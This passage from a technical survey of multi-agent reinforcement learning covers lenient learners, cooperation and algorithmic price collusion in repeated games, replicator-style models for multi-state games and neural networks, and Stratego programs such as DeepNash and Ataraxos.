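| 2 | 0.423 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.307 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.197 | 86% |

For example, ordinary learners with starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 end up playing hare. Both probabilities are above the threshold for κ = 2, so two lenient agents with this κ and the same starting probabilities move towards stag from the start.

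Leniency also reverses the effect of exploration. For ordinary Q-learners, the stag outcome disappears when the temperature rises above about 0.32. With κ = 2, the stag outcome exists at every temperature, and the hare outcome disappears above about 0.67. The better of two stag rewards averages 3.25 against a partner that chooses at random, so stag looks better than hare even when the partner explores heavily.

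Panait and colleagues concluded that performance depends mainly on how lenient the agents are, and hardly at all on which learning algorithm they use. They based this conclusion on differential equations, and an actual program might not behave as those equations describe.

### Simulated learners and mixed pairs

Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011) checked the model in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* by plotting simulated runs of the stag hunt over the predicted vector field. Runs of lenient Q-learning deviated considerably from the arrows, and their paths depended on the agents' initial estimates. When they added the frequency adjustment, which divides the step size by the action's probability, the runs followed the arrows closely whether the initial estimates were low, neutral or high. Bloembergen's thesis, *Multi-agent learning dynamics* (2015), also reports that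 leniency improves coordination in the stag hunt when agents play on a network.

The 2011 experiments also paired a lenient learner with an ordinary one. In the stag hunt, the lenient agent moves towards stag sooner, which gives its partner a reason to follow. Under the replicator equation, the stag basin covers about 42 percent of starting points when one agent uses κ = 2 and the other is ordinary, compared with 26 percent for two ordinary learners.

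The other test game was the battle of the sexes, in which both agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each earns 1 at its preferred outcome, 0.5 at the other's, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. An ordinary learner gives up its preferred action when its partner plays the other one with probability above 0.67. For a lenient learner, the threshold is 0.73 with κ = 2 and 0.87 with κ = 5. The lenient agent therefore holds out longer, and in the simulations its preferred outcome had the larger basin of attraction, so the ordinary learner more often ended up with 0.5.

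### What leniency costs

An agent that learns from the highest reward overvalues actions whose rewards vary by chance. In a partly random version of the climbing game, two agents that both play b receive 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, and the other rewards are unchanged. Against a random partner, the row agent with κ = 3 now values b at 7.51 and a at only 6.63. Collecting more rewards doesn't help, because the highest possible reward is 14 for b and 11 for a. With κ = 1, c looks best, as before, so no value of κ makes a the row agent's best action at this stage.

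Leniency also slows learning. An agent with κ = 5 updates its estimate of an action's value only once every five times it plays that action. If it plays an action 1 percent of the time, collecting five rewards takes 500 rounds on average. By then the partner may have changed its policy, but the formula assumes that the policy stays fixed while the agent collects the rewards.

An agent with different interests can exploit a permanently lenient partner. Suppose one agent in the stag hunt instead earns 5 for hunting hare while its partner hunts stag. That agent can hunt stag only a quarter of the time and still keep a lenient partner with κ = 5 hunting stag, because the partner values stag at 4 − 3 × 0.75⁵ ≈ 3.29 and hare at 3. The partner actually earns 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 per round, while the exploiting agent earns 4.75. The conflict of interest in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't create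 this danger, because leniency raises the apparent value of defection too, and defection still looks better at every κ.

Both chance rewards and exploitation keep the agent's estimate for an action well above the action's average reward, even late in training. Developers should therefore log the plain average next to the lenient estimate to make this gap visible.

### Forgiveness that fades

Wei and Luke's remedy is an algorithm called LMRL2, which starts by learning almost only from good results and gradually becomes an ordinary averaging learner. It gives every action a temperature, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 percent each time the agent plays that action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its current estimate. It learns from a lower reward with probability

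1 − exp(−1/(θT)),

where T is the action's temperature and θ sets how long forgiveness lasts. With θ = 1, this probability is 2 percent at the start and 63 percent after about 780 plays of the action.

Wei and Luke tuned θ separately for each game. With their settings, the probability reaches 63 percent after about 4,000 plays in the original climbing game, 2,200 in the partly random version, and 1,200 in a version where every combination has random rewards. The best settings were thus less forgiving when more rewards were random.

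They compared LMRL2 with other algorithms in 10,000 runs per game. Distributed Q-learning learns only from results that raise its estimates. Hysteretic Q-learning also learns from results that lower them, but with a smaller step size. SOoN mixes an optimistic estimate with an average one according to how often the highest reward occurs. The table gives the number of runs in which both agents learned to play a.

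| Algorithm | Original climbing game | Partly random rewards | Fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| SOoN | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| LMRL2 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Optimism is enough when rewards are fixed, but permanent optimism fails when they are random. LMRL2 was in the statistically best group in eleven of the twelve test games, measured by whether the agents learned to act optimally. Wei and Luke designed LMRL2, but they also tuned its competitors for each game, which makes the comparison fairer. All the games had only two agents.

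The timing of leniency matters as well as its amount. In one run with fully random rewards, the agents preferred a by about step 2,000 but abandoned it for c around step 2,500. They had become less lenient while still exploring, so each agent's exploration lowered the other's estimate of a. LMRL2 reduces this risk by having an agent choose the action with the highest estimate once its average temperature falls below 2. With the settings for this game, an agent at that temperature still ignores about 95 percent of the rewards below its estimate.

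Forgiveness can also delay agents in agreeing on one of several equally good outcomes. In one run of the penalty game with extremely long forgiveness, both agents valued a and c at nearly 10 for thousands of steps. At about step 6,500, one agent committed to a, and the other followed about 250 steps later. Wei and Luke tried six lower settings of θ, from 1 to 100,000, and the agents coordinated in all 1,000 runs at each setting.

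LMRL2 is also sensitive to its initial reward estimates. If an estimate starts above any reward the action can give, the agent ignores nearly every reward until its leniency fades. In the climbing game, performance fell quickly when the initial estimates were above 10. Wei and Luke recommend starting at the lowest possible reward. If the developer doesn't know that value, the agent can use the first reward from each action as its initial estimate, although an unusually high first reward may then mislead it.

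LMRL2's performance also depends heavily on its partner. Paired with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, it reached the best outcome in only 27 of 10,000 runs, far fewer than two ordinary Q-learners did. Wei and Luke left the partner at its default settings, which may explain part of the difference. LMRL2's heavy early exploration probably also contributes, because it teaches an ordinary partner to avoid action a. Paired with distributed Q-learning, LMRL2 succeeded in 9,933 runs of the original game but only 2 runs of the version with fully random rewards. The stag hunt result, where one lenient agent draws an ordinary partner towards the better outcome, therefore does not extend to games with harsher penalties.

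### Leniency in neural networks

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which usually learns by repeatedly sampling past experiences from a replay memory. This complicates the use of leniency that decreases over time, because an agent may replay a failure from early exploration long after it has become less lenient. The failure would then lower its estimate of a good action, even though the partner has since learned to coordinate.

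Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017) addressed this by storing a leniency value with each experience in the replay memory. They found that these agents could learn the best joint policy in difficult coordination tasks, even with random rewards. Hysteretic networks don't need a stored value because they make smaller updates after worse-than-expected results, but they have performed poorly in cooperative tasks with random rewards, as hysteretic Q-learning did in the climbing game.

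## Predicting whether learners will cooperate

The equations in the previous sections can forecast whether agents will learn to cooperate, and simulations can test the forecasts. An agent's disposition here means the policy it ends up with in a given game, rather than a trait that carries over from one game to another. Two agents that learn to hunt stag together in the stag hunt may learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even with the same learning rule and settings. A forecast therefore has to specify the game, the learning rule and its settings. It should also specify the length of training, because some policies look stable for millions of rounds and then change.

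### The baseline forecast

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation predicts mutual defection whenever both agents sometimes defect at the start. In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting point, and about 26 percent of starting points lead to both agents hunting stag.

Random choice can make the starting point irrelevant over a long enough run. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, choosing by a softmax over the payoffs it would get against its partner's current action. The precision of the softmax is 1 divided by its temperature, so higher precision means less random choice. Garrido-Merchán calculates how much of the time two such agents spend at each outcome of the stag hunt in the long run.

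| Precision | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One hunts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | almost never |

Higher precision favours hare because an agent that gives up hare while its partner keeps hunting it loses 2, whereas an agent that gives up stag in the same way loses 1. At a precision of 10, a pair hunting stag switches to hare after about 44,000 revisions on average, but the opposite switch takes about 970 million. A pair that starts with stag will therefore probably still be hunting it after 10,000 revisions, so the baseline's forecast, which depends on where the pair starts, is right for a short run but wrong for a very long one.

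Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners that keep exploring select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and that more training won't change this. The conclusion holds for log-linear learning in this stag hunt, but other learning rules can select a different equilibrium. Lenient learners, for example, can favour stag.

### Cooperation from uneven updating

Q-learners sometimes cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for far longer than the baseline allows. The studies that report this use a version of Q-learning that also counts future rewards:

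Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r + γ max Q − Qᵢ),

where max Q is the agent's highest current estimate and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. In a game without states, the added term is the same for every action. If the agent updated all its estimates at once, the term would have no effect on the policy.

*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) tested what happens when agents update only the estimated value of the action they play. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a temperature of 1 and a step size of 0.01. The usual Q-learning equation predicts that each agent's probability of cooperating settles at 0.227 within a few hundred rounds, whatever the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0, the learners eventually settled there, though by a different path.

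With a discount factor of 0.8, the agents behaved very differently. In one run, they started with estimates near zero and cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time and kept doing so for about two million rounds. Then one agent almost always defected while the other cooperated about a quarter of the time, and finally both policies cycled indefinitely.

The cooperative phase is long because the agent rarely defects and learns little each time it does. Mutual cooperation moves its estimate for cooperating towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting against a cooperator is worth more, 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But if the agent's estimate for defecting is 1, it defects about once in 1.2 million rounds, and each defection raises that estimate by only 0.16.

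Goll and colleagues therefore derived a model that accounts for the uneven updating. The rest point is still at 0.227, but at this temperature it is stable only for discount factors up to about 0.75. Above that, each agent's estimates lag behind its partner's changing policy, and the policies cycle unless both agents start exactly alike. The corrected model reproduces both the long cooperative phase and the later cycles.

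Cooperation also depends on the initial estimates. When Goll and colleagues started them around 25, the most that any action could be worth, the cooperative phase did not occur. With estimates this high, each action returns less than its estimate when played, so the agent keeps trying the other one. A long temporary phase would look the same as a final outcome in a chart of the policy alone, so Goll and colleagues recommend examining every estimate. A slow drift in the estimate for the rarely played action is a sign that learning has not finished.

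Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a related effect in ε-greedy agents, which explore differently. They play the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick an action at random. In the paper's game, two agents each have 2 dollars and can invest them in a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. If g is 1.8, each agent earns 3.6 when both invest and 2 when neither does. If only one invests, it earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. Investing is the cooperative action, but each agent earns more by not investing, whatever the other does.

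With an exploration rate ε of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, simulated agents learned to defect when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't have been punishing each other.

Suppose g is 1.8, all estimates are 35, and both agents have just started to defect. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting by 0.05 × (35 − 2 − 0.9 × 35) = 0.075. Cooperating against a defector would lower the estimate for cooperating by 0.085, but an agent does this in only one round in 20, so its estimate for defecting soon falls below its estimate for cooperating. Both agents then return to cooperation at almost the same time, without having learned how little cooperating against a defector earns. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents'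 estimates "spontaneous coupling".

They proved that if both agents start with the same estimates, the cooperative outcome exists only when the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The last column of the table uses their formula for the share of time that both agents prefer to cooperate.

| Growth factor g | Cooperation is possible if exploration is below | Time preferring cooperation when exploration is 0.1 |
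|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

Below the threshold, mutual defection is stable too, so the initial estimates determine which outcome the agents reach. If the agents start with different estimates, their behaviour can be chaotic, but the formula still comes close to the simulated time shares.

### Price setting as a test case

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms could keep prices high without anyone agreeing to do so. Banchio and Mantegazza apply their model to two firms that can each charge 0.5 or 2. If both charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative action.

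In this example, the firms always charge the price with the higher estimate and ignore future rewards. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, high prices can last indefinitely. If they also work out what the other price would have earned and update both estimates, only the low price lasts. More generally, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update their estimates for all actions at the same rate learn to choose an action that is always better than the others, provided all agents keep exploring.

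This agrees with earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, which used 100 possible prices. Prices stayed above the competitive level when the algorithms updated only the estimated value of the price they chose, and pricing became competitive when they updated the estimates for every price. The update rule alone therefore predicted whether collusion would appear.

### Memory of the previous round

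Agents that remember the previous round can reward cooperation and punish defection, so they are playing a different game. Their policies specify an action for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, which gives 16 deterministic policies.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. In one version, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. When exploration is rare, only three policies can be equilibria in which both agents use the same policy. The table shows how often both agents would cooperate under each policy at an exploration rate of 0.1.

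| Policy | Cooperates after | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Nothing | 0.25% |
| Grim trigger | Mutual cooperation | 2.5% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection | 82% |

After one exploratory defection, agents using grim trigger stop cooperating until both happen to cooperate in the same round, while agents using win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round and then cooperate again. An agent that deliberately defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 0.5 immediately but loses 1 in the next round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium without exploration if the discount factor is above 0.5. With an exploration rate of 0.1, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula raises this threshold to about 0.6.

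Learners can reach this policy even if they start by always defecting, as Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved for self-play. The two players share one table of estimates, which must start high enough. For example, take the investment game with g = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.6, no exploration and these initial estimates:

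| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

At first both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. When it drops below 6, both start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5. When it drops below 8, they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and cooperate in every round from then on.

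Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players that explore, showing that cooperation is very likely if the step size and exploration rate are small enough. In their simulations (100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting), cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. After about 6,000 training iterations, a small neural network trained by deep Q-learning also moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

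The proof depends on self-play because players with the same table change their policies at the same moment. If one of two separate learners began to cooperate first, it would earn only 1.8 and might soon go back to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations as evidence that separate learners still cooperate most of the time.

Bertrand and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if competing stations used them too. This fits algorithmic collusion but does not show what causes it. To investigate, one could force one seller's algorithm to charge the low price for a single round and then let it set the price again. If both sellers' algorithms use win-stay, lose-shift, both would charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. Memoryless learners would hardly react to a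 single round.

### How noise changes the forecast

Learners may not find win-stay, lose-shift even though it is an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn estimated its basin of attraction for Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next round by averaging the agent's estimates under its own policy instead of taking the highest one. They first removed the noise by using exact averages, which is equivalent to learning from infinitely large batches. From 250 random sets of initial estimates, at most 40 to 50 percent of runs reached win-stay, lose-shift. Reaching that level required step sizes and exploration rates below about 0.1.

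They then simulated learners that updated from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, with an exploration rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.3. The share of runs in which the learners played win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 percent after roughly 100,000 rounds. Learners that updated after every round also reached high levels of cooperation but took about a million rounds.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise pushes learners out of the other two policies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. If so, this is the same process as in log-linear learning, where noise favoured hare. Noise favours whichever outcome is hardest to leave, whether or not that outcome is cooperative.

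The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If noise is the cause, cooperation should eventually decline as batches grow, but Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. The main evidence is the contrast between finite and infinitely large batches.

### Finding the cause of a wrong forecast

When agents cooperate although the baseline predicts defection, a developer can change one feature at a time to find out why.

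| Possible cause | Test | What was wrong if cooperation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven updating | Update all actions at the same rate | The chosen equation, which describes a different algorithm |
| Noise | Use much larger batches for the same number of updates | The use of mean dynamics, which leave noise out |
| Memory | Hide the previous round from the agents | The chosen game, which has too few strategies |

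Only noise is an inherent limit of mean dynamics. In the other two cases, a differential equation can still work if it describes the right algorithm and game. Even with a correct equation, someone who looks only at its rest points would miss two million rounds of temporary cooperation.

The causes can also occur together. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners have memory, which makes lasting cooperation possible, and noise, which seems to help them find it. Removing either might reduce cooperation, so a test that supports one cause does not rule out the others.

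### Making a forecast

A forecast should begin by listing the strategies available to the agents, including any that depend on earlier rounds. Suppose that before each long repeated game, two agents each choose either to always defect or to play win-stay, lose-shift. They receive Barfuss and Meylahn's payoffs and do not explore within the game. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Agent's strategy | Partner always defects | Partner uses win-stay, lose-shift |
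|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a kind of stag hunt. Win-stay, lose-shift earns more if the partner chooses it with probability above 0.29, and under the two-population replicator equation about 80 percent of starting points lead to it. This is higher than the 40 to 50 percent in the noise-free simulations, where the agents had 16 policies and adjusted their action for each situation separately. Analyzing a short list of strategies can show that cooperation is possible, but the resulting estimate of how likely it is can be far off.

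The next step is to derive the dynamics from the program's update rule. For an ordinary Q-learner, the equation must track the value estimates, not just the policy. The developer can then find the rest points, check which are stable, and follow the equation from many starting points to map the basins of attraction. Recording how long each path takes is also useful, because a slow path may outlast the planned training.

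Simulations of the actual program should then vary the initial estimates, step size, exploration rate and batch size, and some runs should continue well beyond the planned training time. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi argue in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that stability and sensitivity to settings should be measured directly from individual training runs, because equations for average behaviour can mispredict what particular agents do.

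The forecast should give the share of runs expected to reach each outcome and how long that outcome is expected to last. For Goll and colleagues' learners with a discount factor of 0.8, low initial estimates and a strong initial tendency to cooperate, the forecast should be that many pairs will cooperate for hundreds of thousands or millions of rounds and then start to cycle. It would be wrong to predict lasting cooperation or quick convergence to 0.227.

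## Extending the models to many states and neural networks

In most applications, actions change the situation, or state, in which the agents act next. An action's value then depends partly on what the agent will do in the states that follow. The agents' policies also determine how often they visit each state, and so how much they learn there. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent can treat its partners as part of a fixed environment only while their policies stay the same, and those policies change during training.

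### A two-state dilemma

Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, use a test game with these payoffs:

| State | Both cooperate | Row cooperates, column defects | Row defects, column cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

After each round, the state changes with probability 0.1 if the agents chose the same action and 0.9 if they chose different ones.

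In either state alone, defecting always earns more than cooperating. But the agents can take turns defecting, the row agent in state 1 and the column agent in state 2, while the other cooperates. They then spend half their time in each state and earn 5 per round on average, compared with 3.5 for constant cooperation and 1.5 for constant defection.

Suppose the column agent keeps to this arrangement and the row agent defects in state 1. The table shows the result of each choice the row agent can make in state 2.

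| Action in state 2 | Immediate reward | Chance of moving to state 1 | Share of rounds in state 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 5 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.9 |

Cooperating costs 1 immediately, but it takes the agent back to the state where it earns 10.

### The state-coupled replicator equation

*Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Vrancx, Tuyls and Westra, 2008) introduced the first replicator model for games of this kind. Each agent has a separate learning automaton for each state. When the game returns to a state, the automaton there updates its policy using the average reward per round since its last turn. The model divides the space of policies into cells, each with its own replicator equation, and switches equations at the borders. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, Hennes, Tuyls and Rauterberg showed in 2009 that this switching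 causes jumps that real learners don't make, and replaced the cells with a single system of equations.

To derive it, let r̄(s, a) be an agent's long-run average reward if the agents always play the combination of actions a in state s and follow their current policies elsewhere. If χ is the share of rounds spent in each state under that behaviour, r(s, a) the immediate reward, and f(s′) the expected reward in another state s′, then

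r̄(s, a) = χ(s) r(s, a) + Σ χ(s′) f(s′), with the sum over all other states s′.

Averaging r̄ over the other agent's possible actions gives Fᵢ(s), the long-run value of action i in state s. The automaton follows Cross's rule, so each visit changes xᵢ(s) in proportion to xᵢ(s)[Fᵢ(s) − Σ xⱼ(s)Fⱼ(s)]. Only a share χ(s) of rounds takes place in state s, now measured under the current policies, and so

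dxᵢ(s)/dt = χ(s) xᵢ(s) [Fᵢ(s) − Σ xⱼ(s)Fⱼ(s)].

In the example, if the row agent cooperates half the time in state 2, the agents spend 64 percent of rounds in that state. The row agent's probability of cooperating there rises at the rate 0.64 × 0.25 × (5 − 1.9) ≈ 0.50. The ordinary replicator equation for state 2 alone gives 0.25 × (0 − 1) = −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

According to Bloembergen and colleagues, the state-coupled equation describes these automata far more precisely than the model with cells.

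### The deterministic limit of temporal-difference learning

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms don't wait for a state to recur. In temporal-difference learning, an agent values an action by its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. Barfuss and colleagues removed the noise from such algorithms by letting the agents play an infinitely large batch of rounds between updates. The policy then follows

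xᵢ(s) ← xᵢ(s) exp(αδᵢ(s)/T) / Σ xⱼ(s) exp(αδⱼ(s)/T)

δᵢ(s) = (1 − γ)Rᵢ(s) + γNᵢ(s) − T ln xᵢ(s).

Here Rᵢ(s) is the expected immediate reward, Nᵢ(s) is the expected value of the next state, γ is the discount factor and T is the temperature. The first line applies multiplicative weights in each state, and the last term of the second line produces the entropy term in the Q-learning equation.

Three algorithms fit this form. Q-learning computes Nᵢ(s) as if the agent will choose its best action next, while SARSA uses the agent's actual policy. Actor-critic learning, which keeps estimates for states separate from scores for actions, uses the same Nᵢ(s) as SARSA but has no entropy term. The share of rounds χ(s) does not appear in the equation because an infinite batch contains unlimited experience of every state. The equation can therefore overestimate how fast real agents learn in states they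 rarely visit.

The discount factor determines which outcomes are possible in the two-state dilemma. When the agents take turns, state 1 is worth 10(1 − γ)/(1 + 0.8γ) more to the row agent than state 2. Cooperating in state 2 raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.8 and costs 1 − γ, so it pays if

8γ/(1 + 0.8γ) > 1,

which means a discount factor above about 0.14. The same calculation shows that constant defection remains an equilibrium up to 0.625. Between these values, the starting policies can decide the outcome. Barfuss and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.45 and found that actor-critic learners took turns from one starting point and always defected from another.

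With a temperature of 0.2, SARSA learners earned almost 5 from both starting points, while Q-learners earned clearly less than 5. Exploration probably explains why SARSA learners escaped constant defection. If everyone defects, defecting in state 2 is worth only 0.24 more than cooperating, so at this temperature an agent would still cooperate there about 23 percent of the time. Exploration also helped learners settle in a two-state version of matching pennies, where Q-learners and SARSA learners with small steps reached the even mixture and stayed there, while actor-critic learners appeared to move chaotically.

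Removing the noise from a model can also make its forecasts misleading. When both agents started by choosing evenly in both states, they never came close to taking turns at any discount factor. Two agents with the same policies and settings make the same changes in this game, so neither can take a different role. Starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 were enough to break the symmetry when the discount factor was sufficiently high. Real learners differ by at least that much after a few rounds, so a forecast should not rely on a perfectly symmetric starting point.

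### Why shared weights break the derivation

Both models assume that an agent stores a separate policy for each state. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so learning in one state changes behaviour in others.

In the extreme case, a single weight sets an agent's probability of cooperating in both states. If both agents are built this way, the state is equally likely to change whichever state they are in, so they always spend half their time in each. The game reduces to the average of the two payoff tables: 3.5 each if both cooperate, 1.5 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 10 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the agents learn to defect and earn 1.5 instead of 5.

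A second weight makes turn-taking possible but doesn't remove the interference. Suppose the row agent's log odds of cooperating are w in state 1 and w + v in state 2. The column agent keeps to the turn-taking arrangement. The row agent starts by cooperating half the time in each state and follows the gradient of its average reward.

| How the agent stores its policy | Rate of change of log odds, state 1 | Rate of change of log odds, state 2 |
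|---|---|---|
| Separate weight for each state | −0.275 | +0.475 |
| Shared weight w, plus v in state 2 | +0.200 | +0.675 |

With separate weights, the agent moves towards the correct action in each state, defecting in state 1 and cooperating in state 2. With the shared weight, the larger gradient from state 2 makes it cooperate more in state 1 as well. Against a fixed partner this effect is temporary, because the gradient in state 2 shrinks as the agent learns to cooperate there almost always. But a partner that is also learning responds to the temporary increase in cooperation, and the pair may end up in a different basin of attraction.

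In a larger network, the change in the output for one state is a sum of the gradients in all states, each weighted by how strongly the two states' outputs depend on the same parameters. This overlap changes during training, so two networks with identical policies can learn differently. As with ordinary Q-learning, an equation for the policies alone is therefore not enough to describe learning. To measure the interference between states, a developer can update a copy of the network on experience from one state and record how its policy changes in the others, where a tabular policy would stay the same.

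### Regularized Nash dynamics and DeepNash

Replicator dynamics can be the basis for an algorithm even if they don't exactly describe how a network learns. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, the largest system built this way. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations.

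DeepNash's learning method, regularized Nash dynamics, stops the cycling of plain replicator dynamics in zero-sum games by repeating three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that an agent pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.
2. Run replicator dynamics in this modified game until they settle.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference.

With two actions, the second step follows

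dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g − η(ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(r/(1 − r)))],

where g is again the first action's payoff advantage, r is the reference probability of that action, and η sets the size of the penalty. If r is one half, this is the Q-learning equation with temperature η, apart from its speed. Q-learning settles at a compromise between the game's equilibrium and an even mixture. Moving the reference lets the policies get past that compromise.

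For example, suppose the row agent wins 2 from the column agent if both play heads, 1 if both play tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each agent plays heads a third of the time. With η = 1 and an even mixture as the first reference, the policies settle as follows.

| Repetition | Row agent's probability of heads | Column agent's probability of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
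| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.271 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.401 | 0.233 | 0.121 |

DeepNash approximates the second step with a deep neural network and NeuRD updates. It learned from about 5.5 billion games of self-play, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. ForkLog reports that DeepNash won 97 percent of games against other programs and 84 percent against people on the Gravon platform, where it ranked among the top three players. These results show expert-level play, but win rates don't measure how far a policy is from equilibrium.

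*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program stronger than DeepNash. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer could study its play over three weeks, while Ataraxos did not adapt. Its reinforcement learning took a week on 16 H100 processors and used 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, at about a five-hundredth of the computing cost. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, so its greater strength is not due to the learning method alone.

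Ataraxos uses self-play with a penalty for straying from a random policy, and reduces both the penalty and the size of its updates during training. Matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 shows why the two should shrink together. Under multiplicative weights with a small temperature T, the temperature moves play toward the equilibrium, while finite steps move it away. The temperature's effect is stronger only if the step size is below about 8T. At a temperature of 0.01, play approaches the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05 but moves away from it with a step size of 0.1.

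### A test of ordinary policy gradients

Many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information, and developed more complicated algorithms from game theory. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief with seven algorithms in five games: a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, but are small enough to compute exploitability exactly.

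For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five with ten new seeds, which prevented lucky first runs from deciding the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

| Approach | Algorithm | Exploitability results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradients | PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Best overall, and about equal to each other |
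| Regularized Nash dynamics | R-NaD | Matched or approached the best in a few cases, but usually did worse |
| Best responses to the average of past policies | NFSP | Matched or approached the best in a few cases, but usually did worse |
| Best responses to an equilibrium mixture of past policies | PSRO | Mostly poor, with occasional success in one game |
| Minimising regret at each information state | ESCHER | Poor in every game |

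The runs were short compared with DeepNash's training, and exploitability was still falling in preliminary longer runs, so R-NaD might do better with more training. Rudolph and colleagues also note that four of the games are similar and that they tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach. Samuel Sokota, a team member, had helped develop magnetic mirror descent, but the equal tuning effort and exact measurements make the comparison more convincing than most.

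Magnetic mirror descent maximises expected reward minus one penalty for distance from a fixed policy and another for distance from the current policy. When the policy is stored in a table and the fixed policy is an even mixture of actions, its small-step limit is the replicator equation with an entropy term, the same form as for Q-learning. The test result therefore casts doubt on the need for additions to this equation, such as R-NaD's moving reference policy, but not on replicator theory itself.

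In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Averaging can help by smoothing out cycles in the policy or by reducing noise, but the match results aren't enough to separate these effects.

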